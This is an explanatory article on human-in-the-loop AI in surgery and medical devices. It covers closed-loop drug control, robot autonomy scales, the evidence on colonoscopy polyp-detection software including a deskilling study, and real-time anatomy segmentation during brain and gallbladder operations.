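# Human-in-the-loop AI in surgery and medical devices: when real-time assistance helps and when autonomous action needs limits

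## Who decides and who acts when AI works with a clinician

Human-in-the-loop AI in medicine is software that interprets data about a patient, or controls a machine that treats the patient, while a clinician keeps some control over the result. Some programs mark suspicious tissue on a live endoscope image. Others predict a complication, set a drug dose or steer a cutting tool. Many automatic devices follow fixed control rules much older than current AI instead of learning from data. Both old and new devices raise the question of how much a machine may do to a patient without a person checking first.

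Suppose a patient is under general anaesthesia for a long abdominal operation. A catheter in an artery feeds a pressure sensor, and the mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) has drifted down from 80 to 70 millimetres of mercury. Guidelines generally recommend a minimum of 65 for patients in shock. Software could simply show the number. It could also warn that the pressure will soon fall too low. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning system that gives anaesthetists such a warning up to 20 minutes ahead. Software could recommend a drug and a dose, such as an infusion of norepinephrine, which narrows the blood vessels. Or it could run the drug pump itself and keep adjusting the dose as the pressure changes. In the surgery itself, a machine might move an instrument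 through tissue.

*Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in ordinary practice, clinicians connect two digital devices by reading the monitor and then setting the pump by hand.

### In the loop and on the loop

When software shows, warns or recommends, the human is *in the loop*: the machine's output has no effect until a person acts on it or approves it, so an anaesthetist can still reject a bad recommendation. When the pump adjusts the dose by itself, the human is *on the loop*, watching and able to step in. The difference is clearest when the person's attention lapses, because a machine with a human on the loop carries on, while one with a human in the loop does nothing until the person responds. Surgical robots can work either way. A robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements keeps the surgeon in the loop, while one that mills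 bone along an approved plan leaves the surgeon on the loop.

The self-adjusting pump is an example of *closed-loop control*, in which a device measures something in the patient, compares it with a target and changes the treatment by itself. It then measures again, so the effect of one dose helps to set the next. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* compares this to cruise control in a car, and distinguishes control of the device from control of the patient. A ventilator that holds the oxygen concentration at the value a clinician chose is only regulating itself. If it changes the concentration because the patient's blood oxygen has dropped, it has taken over a treatment decision. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), calls this "physiologic closed-loop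 control".

Such a machine needs both inhibitors and overrides. An *inhibitor* is any built-in limit that prevents, bounds, pauses or stops an action the machine would otherwise take, such as a maximum infusion rate. An *override* lets a person cancel the machine's action and take over immediately. Inhibitors work at machine speed but only against dangers the designers foresaw, whereas a person can use an override against an unforeseen danger if they notice it in time. People can also bypass inhibitors. Sriram and colleagues cite a multicentre study that found errors in 60% of infusions from pumps with programmed dose limits. Most of the errors did no harm, but they included staff bypassing the limits.

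### Four functions

"In the loop" is still a coarse description, because a clinician may be in the loop for one part of a task and out of it for another. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, has a finer one. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), a technical report that engineers cite as IEC/TR 60601-4-1, divides a task into four functions:

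- *Generate*: produce the possible courses of action.
- *Select*: choose among them.
- *Execute*: carry out the choice.
- *Monitor*: collect data on how it is going.

A designer can give each function to a person, to the machine or to both. The report is guidance that manufacturers don't have to follow. Its committee set out to cover robots but realised that ordinary medical equipment already had some degree of autonomy, so the worked examples include an automated external defibrillator as well as a robotic exoskeleton for the legs.

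In the operating room, the options for a falling blood pressure might be to give fluid, start norepinephrine, lighten the anaesthetic, or ask the surgeon whether something is bleeding. A plain monitor does only part of the monitoring. A recommending program generates options, perhaps in ranked order, and leaves the anaesthetist to select and execute one. The closed-loop pump executes, monitors, and selects a new dose every few seconds. But it selects only the dose, because a person has already chosen the drug and the target, and it cannot generate other options such as looking for a bleeding vessel.

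Sriram and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested their automatic controller on two anaesthetised pigs. The pig that received norepinephrine was probably in shock from blood loss, for which transfusion is the better treatment. The controller worked as designed, using the drug it had to raise the blood pressure, but it kept the pressure on target only 57% of the time, on average. An anaesthetist watching only the pump would have learned that the pressure was hard to hold, but would have had to find the reason elsewhere.

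*How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) divides the functions differently. It proposes an assistant for operations through an endoscope, a camera tube that carries instruments. The surgeon selects the task, such as having the forceps pull back a flap of the gut lining. The model then generates the detailed movements of each instrument, monitors the tissue and its own uncertainty, and executes small motions inside safety limits. It may also make minor selections within bounds that people approved beforehand. Wang and colleagues describe the surgeon as "in- or on-the-loop", and both terms apply, because the surgeon is in the loop when choosing the task and on the loop while the forceps move. This is a design proposal, so nobody yet knows how well a surgeon could supervise the assistant.

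The same scheme clarifies the word "autonomous", which IEC reserves for full autonomy and advises people to use with care. The self-adjusting pump is not autonomous by that standard, no matter how little attention it needs from minute to minute.

### The scale from 0 to 5

Most writing on surgical robots instead rates autonomy with a single number. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels in *Medical robotics*, noting that self-driving cars had such a scale and medical robots did not. The examples below come from that paper, except the bone-milling robot at level 3, which comes from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a review of robots that the FDA cleared for sale between 2015 and 2023.

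| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A remotely operated robot that reproduces the surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control while the robot guides or restrains the motion | "Virtual fixtures", software boundaries that constrain where an instrument can go |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon starts a specific task and the robot performs it | The surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should run and the robot sews it |
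| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan, and carries it out once the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which plans a joint operation from the patient's anatomy and mills the bone while the surgeon watches |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates while a senior surgeon oversees it |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robotic surgeon able to do everything a general surgeon does, which in 2017 was science fiction |

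Lee and colleagues define the levels by the four functions. At level 1 the surgeon does everything with some help. At level 2 the machine executes a chosen task, at level 3 it also generates the plan, and at level 4 it also selects the plan, subject to the surgeon's approval. At level 5 it no longer needs that approval. None of the robots in their review had reached level 4.

So the six-level scale assumes that machines take over functions in a fixed order, with execution first, then planning, then choice. Real devices need not follow that order. A program that recommends a drug generates options but executes nothing, so it has no obvious place on the scale. Even if each of the four functions belonged wholly to a person or wholly to a machine, there would be 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements, too many for six levels to distinguish. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*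 fairly describes the scale as a simplification of IEC's scheme.

A robot's autonomy level often leaves out what a patient would most want to know, such as how much harm an error could cause. Lee and colleagues rate each robot by its most advanced capability, and they place both Senhance and AquaBeam at level 2. The automated features they list for Senhance include camera control. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, following a treatment map. A camera that drifts to the wrong place is a nuisance the surgeon can see, but a jet that removes the wrong tissue can seriously injure the patient.

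Experts also assign different levels to the same devices. Yang and colleagues put remotely operated robots at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at level 1 and keep level 0 for operations with no robot. Lee and colleagues put robots that mill bone to an approved plan at level 3, but Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put them at level 4. They also place pacemakers and implanted defibrillators at level 5 "in all but name", since these sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved. That is a reasonable reading of the words "no human needed", but a pacemaker does one narrow job, and level 5 on the original scale was a machine that could do everything a general surgeon does. A device's level reflects only loosely how much supervision it gets, and is a poor guide to how difficult the task is or how badly it can go wrong. Lee and colleagues themselves caution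 that risk depends on the procedure.

### Speed against detection

The case for letting a machine act starts with how poorly people make slow, repetitive adjustments. Sriram and colleagues cite a finding that intensive care nurses following detailed instructions for norepinephrine took a median of 32 minutes to reach the patient's goals. They also cite a randomised trial of drugs that raise blood pressure in shock, in which 68 to 69% of hourly readings lay outside the target range even though researchers were paying close attention. When their own controller gave a pig clevidipine, a drug that lowers blood pressure, the pressure fell by more than 15 millimetres of mercury in about a minute. They have not yet compared the controller with human operators, and the pig's blood pressure was normal to begin with, so the difference in speed is only suggestive.

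The case against autonomous control starts with faulty measurements. An arterial line can exaggerate the peaks of the pressure wave, a fault called underdamping. Sriram and colleagues cite a report of it in 30.7% of cardiovascular surgery patients, with systolic (peak) pressure reading 28.5 mmHg too high on average. A controller that relied on systolic pressure could get a reading of 120 when the true value was nearer 92, and would give more of the drug that was already lowering it. A tired clinician might make the same mistake but would perhaps look at the patient before repeating it, whereas the controller would repeat it every few seconds.

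The central dilemma is that a fast machine may prevent harm that a slow or tired person would cause, but it may also do harm before anyone notices. The FDA guidance credits closed-loop devices with timely therapy and fewer human errors, but warns that reduced clinician involvement creates hazards, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. IEC sees a worrying precedent in aviation, where airlines often introduced automation to reduce risk and it later proved a major contributor to fatal accidents. Yang and colleagues predict that the risk of harmful malfunction will rise as human oversight falls. They offer no data for this, and pacemakers don't fit the prediction easily because they work with little human oversight.

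### Four things to watch

Whether a machine should act by itself depends less on its level of autonomy than on how much time is available, whether the action can be reversed, how reliable the sensor is, and whether a person can detect an error.

With twenty minutes' warning of low blood pressure, an anaesthetist has time to check the sensor, ask about blood loss and choose a drug, so little is lost if the machine only recommends treatment. An implanted defibrillator treats heart rhythms that can kill within minutes, so it would be useless if it had to wait for a cardiologist's approval. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* notes that automation shortens response times but makes it less clear who is responsible when the algorithm's action causes harm, and calls for clinician override and full logs of why the device acted.

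Milled bone cannot be put back. A nurse can stop an infusion, but that may come too late to reverse a brain injury. In a US registry of patients with severe high blood pressure, 6% of those with neurological emergencies had their pressure lowered so far that staff had to stop the intravenous drug. These patients died at about 3.5 times the rate of the others, though the drug may not explain all of the difference, because sicker patients may be more likely to have their pressure fall too far.

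Sensor accuracy matters more in a closed loop because a false reading leads directly to treatment. A catheter tip resting against the artery wall gives a flattened signal, and Sriram and colleagues say that often only an astute clinician catches it, by noticing an odd waveform or a patient who looks well despite an alarming reading. Outright equipment failures seem rare. A voluntary database of 10,518 anaesthesia incidents included 27 involving arterial pressure equipment. Six of those came from a sensor mounted at the wrong height. In one of the six, nobody recognised that the patient's pressure was low, and several organs failed.

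That patient's sensor was working but in the wrong place, so it produced a plausible wrong number, the hardest kind of error for a supervisor to detect. The same problem occurs in surgery, where a cutter that accurately follows a mistaken plan looks to the surgeon just like one that follows a correct plan. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that robots display their confidence and slow down, stop or hand back control when confidence falls or sensor data conflict. This should help with smoke, blood or a loose cable, but not with a single sensor at the wrong height, because there is no second reading to conflict with the first.

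## Polyp detection during colonoscopy

A colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel through a thin, flexible tube with a camera at its tip. The clinician who handles the tube, the endoscopist, looks mainly for polyps, small growths on the bowel lining. One common kind, the adenoma, can turn into cancer over the years, so endoscopists remove the adenomas they find. The standard measure of their work is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopist has a low rate are more likely to develop bowel cancer later.

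Endoscopists miss 26% of adenomas, according to an estimate cited in the World Endoscopy Organization's position statement, *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Some of these lie on parts of the lining that the camera never shows. Others appear on the screen but go unnoticed, and software can help only with those.

### A box on the screen

The endoscopist pushes the tube to the far end of the bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. Meanwhile, a computer-aided detection program analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, sometimes also playing a sound. The endoscopist looks again and decides whether the marked area is a polyp and whether to remove it.

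The program controls neither the tube nor the cutting tools, so it cannot itself tear the bowel or make it bleed. It can still do harm indirectly, even with a human in the loop throughout. A false box may lead the endoscopist to remove a harmless polyp. A missing box does harm if the endoscopist has come to rely on the boxes and looks less carefully where there are none. The endoscopist can dismiss a false box by looking again, but nothing on the screen prompts them to check for a missing one.

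Some systems also classify the polyps they find. These include four of the ten systems reviewed in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to fund. Mislabelling a polyp is riskier than marking the wrong spot, because an endoscopist who trusts a "harmless" label may leave a dangerous polyp in place. NICE's clinical experts complained that some systems class sessile serrated lesions, which are hard to see and can become cancer, as insignificant. NICE allows classification only in research.

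### What the trials found

*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) pools results from 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used the software and in 36.7% when they did not. In six smaller trials, with 2,018 patients, the software cut the share of adenomas missed from 35% to 16%.

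The gain is much smaller for the polyps that matter most. An advanced adenoma is one that is at least 10 millimetres across or looks more dangerous under the microscope. Endoscopists found an advanced adenoma or an advanced serrated lesion in 12.7% of patients with the software and 11.5% without it, a difference that was barely statistically significant. In *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) analysed each commercial system separately and found no significant gain in advanced adenomas for any of them. Splitting the data leaves fewer patients in each comparison, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Still, most of the extra adenomas are small, and one of NICE's experts estimated that less than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimetres ever become cancer.

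The systems may also differ in how much they raise the detection rate. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pools 48 trials with 38,986 patients, estimates relative increases of 26% for Olympus's ENDO-AID, 18% for Fujifilm's CAD EYE and 15% for Medtronic's GI Genius. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence for preferring one system over another.

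Endoscopists who already find a lot of adenomas seem to gain little from detection software. In a trial of 1,399 people reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the adenoma detection rate was 54.7% with the software and 53.9% without, although the software helped endoscopists find sessile serrated lesions in more patients (9.0% against 6.0%). *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan. Adenoma detection increased significantly only in patients who had tested positive for blood in the stool, and tiny adenomas accounted for that increase.

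A weakness of all the trials is that endoscopists know whether the software is on. They may concentrate harder than usual during a trial, and several studies of everyday practice found no benefit. The best evidence that the software helps in everyday practice comes from the US Veterans Affairs health system, which gave GI Genius to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others. Detection rose, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

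### Cancers prevented, and the price

None of the trials reviewed by Downes and colleagues measured whether the software prevents cancer. The available estimates come from a simulation in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Halvorsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), which modelled Europeans in their sixties for ten years after a screening colonoscopy. Bowel cancer developed in 82 in 10,000 people without the software and 71 in 10,000 with it, but the uncertainty range runs from 43 fewer cancers to 21 more. Deaths fell from 15 to 13 in 10,000, with a range that also includes no benefit.

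The main drawback is more colonoscopies. Doctors call patients back for surveillance after finding adenomas, and in the simulation the number needing it rose from about 2,645 to 3,280 in 10,000, or roughly 58 more people for each cancer avoided. The added burden was much smaller in programmes that offer colonoscopy only after a positive stool test, where just over half of patients needed surveillance with or without the software.

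The simulation also relies on a doubtful conversion of extra adenomas into avoided cancers, based on the link between detection rates and cancer in an observational study. NICE's experts pointed out that this kind of evidence predates AI, and that the endoscopists with high detection rates probably had better technique and exposed more of the bowel lining, which software cannot do. If so, the simulation is too optimistic. But ten years may be too short for a small adenoma to become a cancer, which could make the simulation too pessimistic.

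The other drawbacks look modest. With the software, endoscopists found polyps with no potential for cancer in 34.0% of patients, compared with 28.8% without it, and many of those polyps would have been removed unnecessarily. The simulation predicts 20 bleeds in 10,000 patients instead of 19, and no extra perforations. Inspection takes about half a minute longer, and some endoscopists find the software distracting.

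### Same trials, different advice

In March 2025 three expert panels published advice based on these trials and this simulation, and reached different conclusions. Bretthauer and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), weakly recommended the software for screening and surveillance, by 13 votes to 6. A panel working with the medical journal The BMJ weakly recommended against routine use (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*). The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against the software because the evidence on cancer was too uncertain (Sultan and colleagues, 2025, *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*).

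The ESGE and BMJ panels tried to predict what most well-informed patients would want. Most of the ESGE panel thought patients would accept extra surveillance for a small chance of avoiding cancer, while the BMJ panel thought they would not. Bretthauer and colleagues acknowledge that the BMJ panel found no studies of patients' preferences about this software, so both panels were largely guessing.

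*Same evidence but different recommendations* (2025) suggests that panel membership also influenced the recommendations. ESGE's panel consisted entirely of clinicians, while AGA's also included research methodologists and the BMJ's included both methodologists and patients. It is plausible that clinicians who perform colonoscopies value finding polyps more than patients do, but three panels are too few to show this.

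In March 2026, NICE considered whether the NHS should pay for polyp-detection software. In its economic model, each system had about a 50% chance of being good value. NICE therefore let hospitals use six systems for four years, on condition that the companies collect evidence on the size of the adenomas found and on cancers that appear after colonoscopy. This seems the most useful of the four answers because it requires research into the software's effect on cancer, about which little is known. NICE also specified that the software cannot replace the endoscopist's own review.

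### The Polish study of unaided detection

The trials compare endoscopists with and without the software, but they do not show what happens to an endoscopist's own ability after months of using it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for deskilling, the loss of a person's own ability after relying on a machine.

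Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centres, in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski. The centres introduced ENDO-AID in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give people time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

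Before the AI software was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found them in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. The rate fell at all four centres, and the overall fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, which suggests that the endoscopists were missing mostly lower-risk ones, but advanced adenomas were too rare in this sample to be sure.

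Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who grow used to prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. They also conclude that, if exposure to AI makes endoscopists worse when they work without it, the comparison groups in the randomised trials did worse than normal and the trials overstated the software's benefit. The Veterans Affairs result is somewhat reassuring because its comparison facilities had not been given the devices.

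### How strong is the evidence?

The biggest problem is that the centres became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 before the software to 1,382 after it. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, and the records do not include inspection times. Patients in the later group were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The statistical adjustment covers age and sex but not any unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases.

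The detection rate on days with AI also suggests a wider cause. It was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the endoscopists achieved before they had the software, although the difference was not statistically significant. After AI was introduced, the centres found adenomas in 331 of 1,382 patients (24.0%) across days with and without it. Deskilling might explain the lower rate on days with AI if it was severe enough to cancel out the software's help, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would be a simpler explanation.

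Chance may have played a part too. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, as you would expect if some of those centres had just had an unusually good three months. The same pattern appears among the endoscopists. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and called the Polish result an early signal.

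The study closest to a replication did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had GI Genius, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

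| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced endoscopists improved while the software was on. The results for the experienced group are precise enough to make a decline as steep as the Polish one unlikely, at least for polyps of this size.

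The two studies could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested people after the software had been permanently removed, whereas the Polish endoscopists were switching between working with and without it, so the effect may be a temporary lapse of attention. The Norwegian count also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish endoscopists missed. However, the Norwegian study ran for more than three years, and the inexperienced endoscopists' learning over that time could have hidden some deskilling. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in unaided detection, has the same weakness.

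NAIAD, a British study in NHS hospitals, used the same before, during and after design. NICE's committee decided that changes in the mix of patients would make any difference between the periods hard to interpret. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works with and without AI in random order. Laboratory experiments on automation bias, covered in a later section, can control conditions more tightly but do not involve real patients.

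### A worked example

At the pooled trial rates, endoscopists find an adenoma in 367 of 1,000 patients without the software and in 447 with it, a difference of 80. With the software, they find an advanced lesion in about 12 more patients and a polyp with no potential for cancer in 52 more. Inspecting all 1,000 patients takes about nine hours longer in total.

If regular use lowers unaided detection by 6 percentage points, as in Poland, endoscopists working without the software find adenomas in 307 patients per 1,000 instead of 367. If the software is unavailable for one colonoscopy in 20, the hospital finds adenomas in 76 more patients among the 950 colonoscopies with it (950 × 0.08) and 3 fewer among the 50 without it (50 × 0.06), a net gain of 73. The loss outweighs the gain only if the software runs in fewer than about 43% of colonoscopies, where 80 × 0.43 roughly equals 60 × 0.57. A hospital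 that gave up the software altogether would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 until its endoscopists recovered their old habits, which the Norwegian results suggest they would.

This arithmetic assumes that endoscopists keep finding adenomas in 447 patients per 1,000 whenever the software is on. In the Polish centres, colonoscopies with AI found adenomas in about 31 fewer patients per 1,000 than colonoscopies did before AI was introduced. If the software caused that drop, keeping it on all the time would not make up for the lost skill.

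## AI that reads live video of an operation

In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London removed a tumour from a patient's pituitary, a marble-sized hormone gland at the base of the brain, while an AI program analysed the video from their camera. The 11-millimetre tumour was pressing on the nerves to 48-year-old Rhys Hibbert's eyes and could eventually have blinded him. University College London (UCL), which developed the program, called this the first use of AI to support a neurosurgeon in real time during surgery, in a statement reposted by Human Progress. It was a first only for brain surgery, because surgeons in Strasbourg had already removed gallbladders with live AI predictions on a screen, according to BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room*.

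### What the London program did

Surgeons reach pituitary tumours by passing an endoscope through the nose to the base of the skull. The tumour lies behind bone and a tough membrane, very close to the optic nerves and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain. Choosing where to go in is difficult because anatomy varies from person to person. According to Antena 3's *Inteligența artificială a ajutat neurochirurgii din Londra într-o operație pe creier*, a Romanian summary of a BBC report, surgeons leave some of the tumour behind in 25 to 50% of these operations and injure a major blood vessel in 0.5 to 2%. A British surgeon does only 10 to 20 a year on average.

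The program showed the live video on a second screen and marked the safest places to enter and where vessels and nerves were most likely to be. The surgeons, Hani Marcus and Danyal Khan, decided where to cut and how much tissue to remove, and the program controlled no instruments. Marcus later co-wrote an article for The Pituitary Foundation, a patient charity, explaining that the display stays off until the surgeon turns it on with a foot pedal, and that it shows how confident the program is in its prediction.

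The operation was part of a small trial designed mainly to test whether the system works safely in an operating room. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research and Google paid for the trial, according to the charity brainstrust. The team's report, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, covers the first six patients. The system ran in four of the operations. In the other two, a bug that made it reboot disabled it before surgery began. The team found no complications caused by the AI and no significant distraction to the surgeon. Between operations, they added more anatomical structures, including the carotid arteries, and trained the model on more video.

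The team describes the display in these first operations as an educational aid. In a registration that appears to be for the same trial, republished by Syfrah (2026), the output goes to tablets for trainee surgeons and nurses "rather than the lead surgeon", and the plan is for about six operations followed by 20 to 30 more. News reports suggested a larger role. The headline of Iraola Iribarren's *AI guides live brain surgery in the UK to save patient's sight* (2026) implies that the AI saved Hibbert's sight. He woke up seeing much better, but taking a tumour off the optic nerves often improves vision without AI, and one operation cannot show what the program added.

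The lack of complications is also weak evidence. Even if surgeons injure a major vessel in 2% of operations, a series of six would include no such injury 89% of the time. Marcus and his co-author say that the study was not designed to show fewer complications, and that patients' hormone results and time in hospital were broadly similar to those of earlier patients.

### Bile ducts and the critical view of safety

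Gallbladder removal is a better place to look for a benefit, because it is one of the most common operations and surgeons have an agreed test for when it is safe to cut. The gallbladder stores bile and connects to the main bile duct through a side branch called the cystic duct. To remove the gallbladder, surgeons cut the cystic duct and the artery beside it, usually working through small incisions while watching a screen. The most feared mistake is cutting the main bile duct instead, which can lead to infection, repeated operations and sometimes death.

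Major bile duct injuries occur in about 0.15 to 0.36% of gallbladder operations, according to a 2026 review by Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. The review cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, 97% of which were caused mainly by a visual illusion. Typically the surgeon mistook the main duct for the cystic duct and cut it with sound technique. Software that recognises anatomy is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

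The agreed test is the *critical view of safety*. Before cutting, the surgeon should be able to confirm three things:

- Fat and fibrous tissue no longer cover the triangle between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile duct.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is separated from the liver.

Surgeons do not always achieve this view, and they sometimes disagree about whether they have. In a badly inflamed abdomen, trying to achieve it can be dangerous.

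A randomised trial in Toronto is testing two programs. GoNoGoNet colours the video green where it is safe to cut and red where it is not. DeepCVS displays text on how fully the surgeon has met each of the three criteria. Surgeons can switch between the two programs or turn them off at any time, according to the trial's registration, republished by Syfrah (2025).

### How a program learns to colour tissue

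Colouring zones on a video requires *segmentation*, assigning a label to every pixel of an image. Developers first ask surgeons to draw outlines on still frames from recorded operations. A neural network then estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to each category, such as "danger zone" or "gallbladder". Over many rounds of training, an algorithm compares these estimates with the surgeons' outlines and adjusts the network to reduce the errors. In the operating room, the network labels new frames as they arrive and the display colours them. A program that judges the critical view can learn in a similar way, from surgeons' verdicts on whether each criterion was met.

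The network can only learn where the surgeons believed each structure was when they drew the outlines. Cosma and colleagues warn that annotators disagree and often cannot see the whole structure. The problem is worse in pituitary surgery, where bone hides some important arteries and an outline on the video is partly an educated guess. A network that reproduces those outlines perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes the annotators share.

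### Scoring the overlap

Researchers usually score segmentation by how well the predicted region overlaps the one the surgeons drew. The most common measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area inside both regions divided by the area inside either:

IoU = area in both ÷ area in either

An IoU of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. The *Dice score* is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. It ranks predictions in the same order as IoU but gives higher numbers, so an IoU of 0.7 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.82.

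Neither score reflects where the error is. Suppose the true danger zone is a square with 10-millimetre sides, and the surgeon is cutting along its left edge.

| What the program colours red | IoU | Dice | What it means for the surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but a 1 mm strip on the left | 0.90 | 0.95 | A cut at the edge of the red goes 1 mm into the danger zone |
| All but a 1 mm strip on the right | 0.90 | 0.95 | No harm while the surgeon stays on the left |
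| A square 0.25 mm too small on every side | 0.90 | 0.95 | A cut at the edge goes 0.25 mm into the zone |
| The whole zone plus 1 mm on every side | 0.69 | 0.82 | The cut stays outside the zone |

The safest display gets the lowest score because the measure penalises an extra margin just as it penalises a gap. According to UCL's statement, an error of a millimetre near the pituitary can cause blindness, stroke or death, so the gap in the first row could matter a great deal. A robot that steered by the same colours could cut into the gap before anyone noticed. The later section on surgical robots covers this risk.

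*Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*, which covers 25 studies of gallbladder surgery, found average IoUs between 0.5 and 0.7, well below 0.90. Programs did better when they only had to detect the bile ducts, with average precision as high as 98%. Averaging over many frames can also hide failures. A program that scores 0.74 on 95 frames and misses the danger zone completely on five others still averages 0.70.

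### Do surgeons operate differently?

The most direct evidence on surgeons' technique comes from a simulation study by the London team. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, 19 neurosurgeons removed tumours from realistic models with and without the AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. On a standard rating of surgical technique, they averaged 19.8 with the AI and 17.3 without it. The 15 trainees gained 2.6 points, and the published averages imply that the four experts gained about 2, so the study is weak evidence for the team's conclusion that the AI mainly helped trainees.

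*An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained on 73 videos of gallbladder surgery to mark an "alert zone" around the structures that surgeons should avoid. It scored an IoU (a measure of overlap) of about 0.70 for that zone on 100 frames from other operations. Ten surgeons in their fifth or sixth year of training then answered questions about videos, randomly assigned to work with or without the program. Those with it chose a safe place to cut 90% of the time, compared with 58% for those without it. The difference is large, but the surgeons had no patient in front of them, and the program marked the very zone they had to avoid.

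AI can also change surgeons' minds for the worse. The systematic review reports that AI led to a change in the marked anatomy in 27% of cases, and that 70% of those changes were safer. That is about 19 safer changes and 8 neutral or worse ones per 100 cases. Whether the safer changes outweigh the others depends on how bad the worst of those eight are, which the percentages do not show.

Nobody has yet shown that these programs prevent bile duct injuries. Cosma and colleagues examined 39 studies of gallbladder programs in detail:

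| Furthest stage reached | Studies |
|---|---|
| Tests on recorded video, with no outside check | 24 |
| Tests on video from other hospitals or later periods | 8 |
| Trial runs during real operations | 6 |
| Monitoring after the program entered use | 1 |

Only one study examined a program in use, and it measured how surgeons worked. None of the 39 studies found fewer injuries or any other benefit to patients. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery*, Malerba, Vladimirov and colleagues (2026) warn against treating accuracy scores as evidence of better outcomes.

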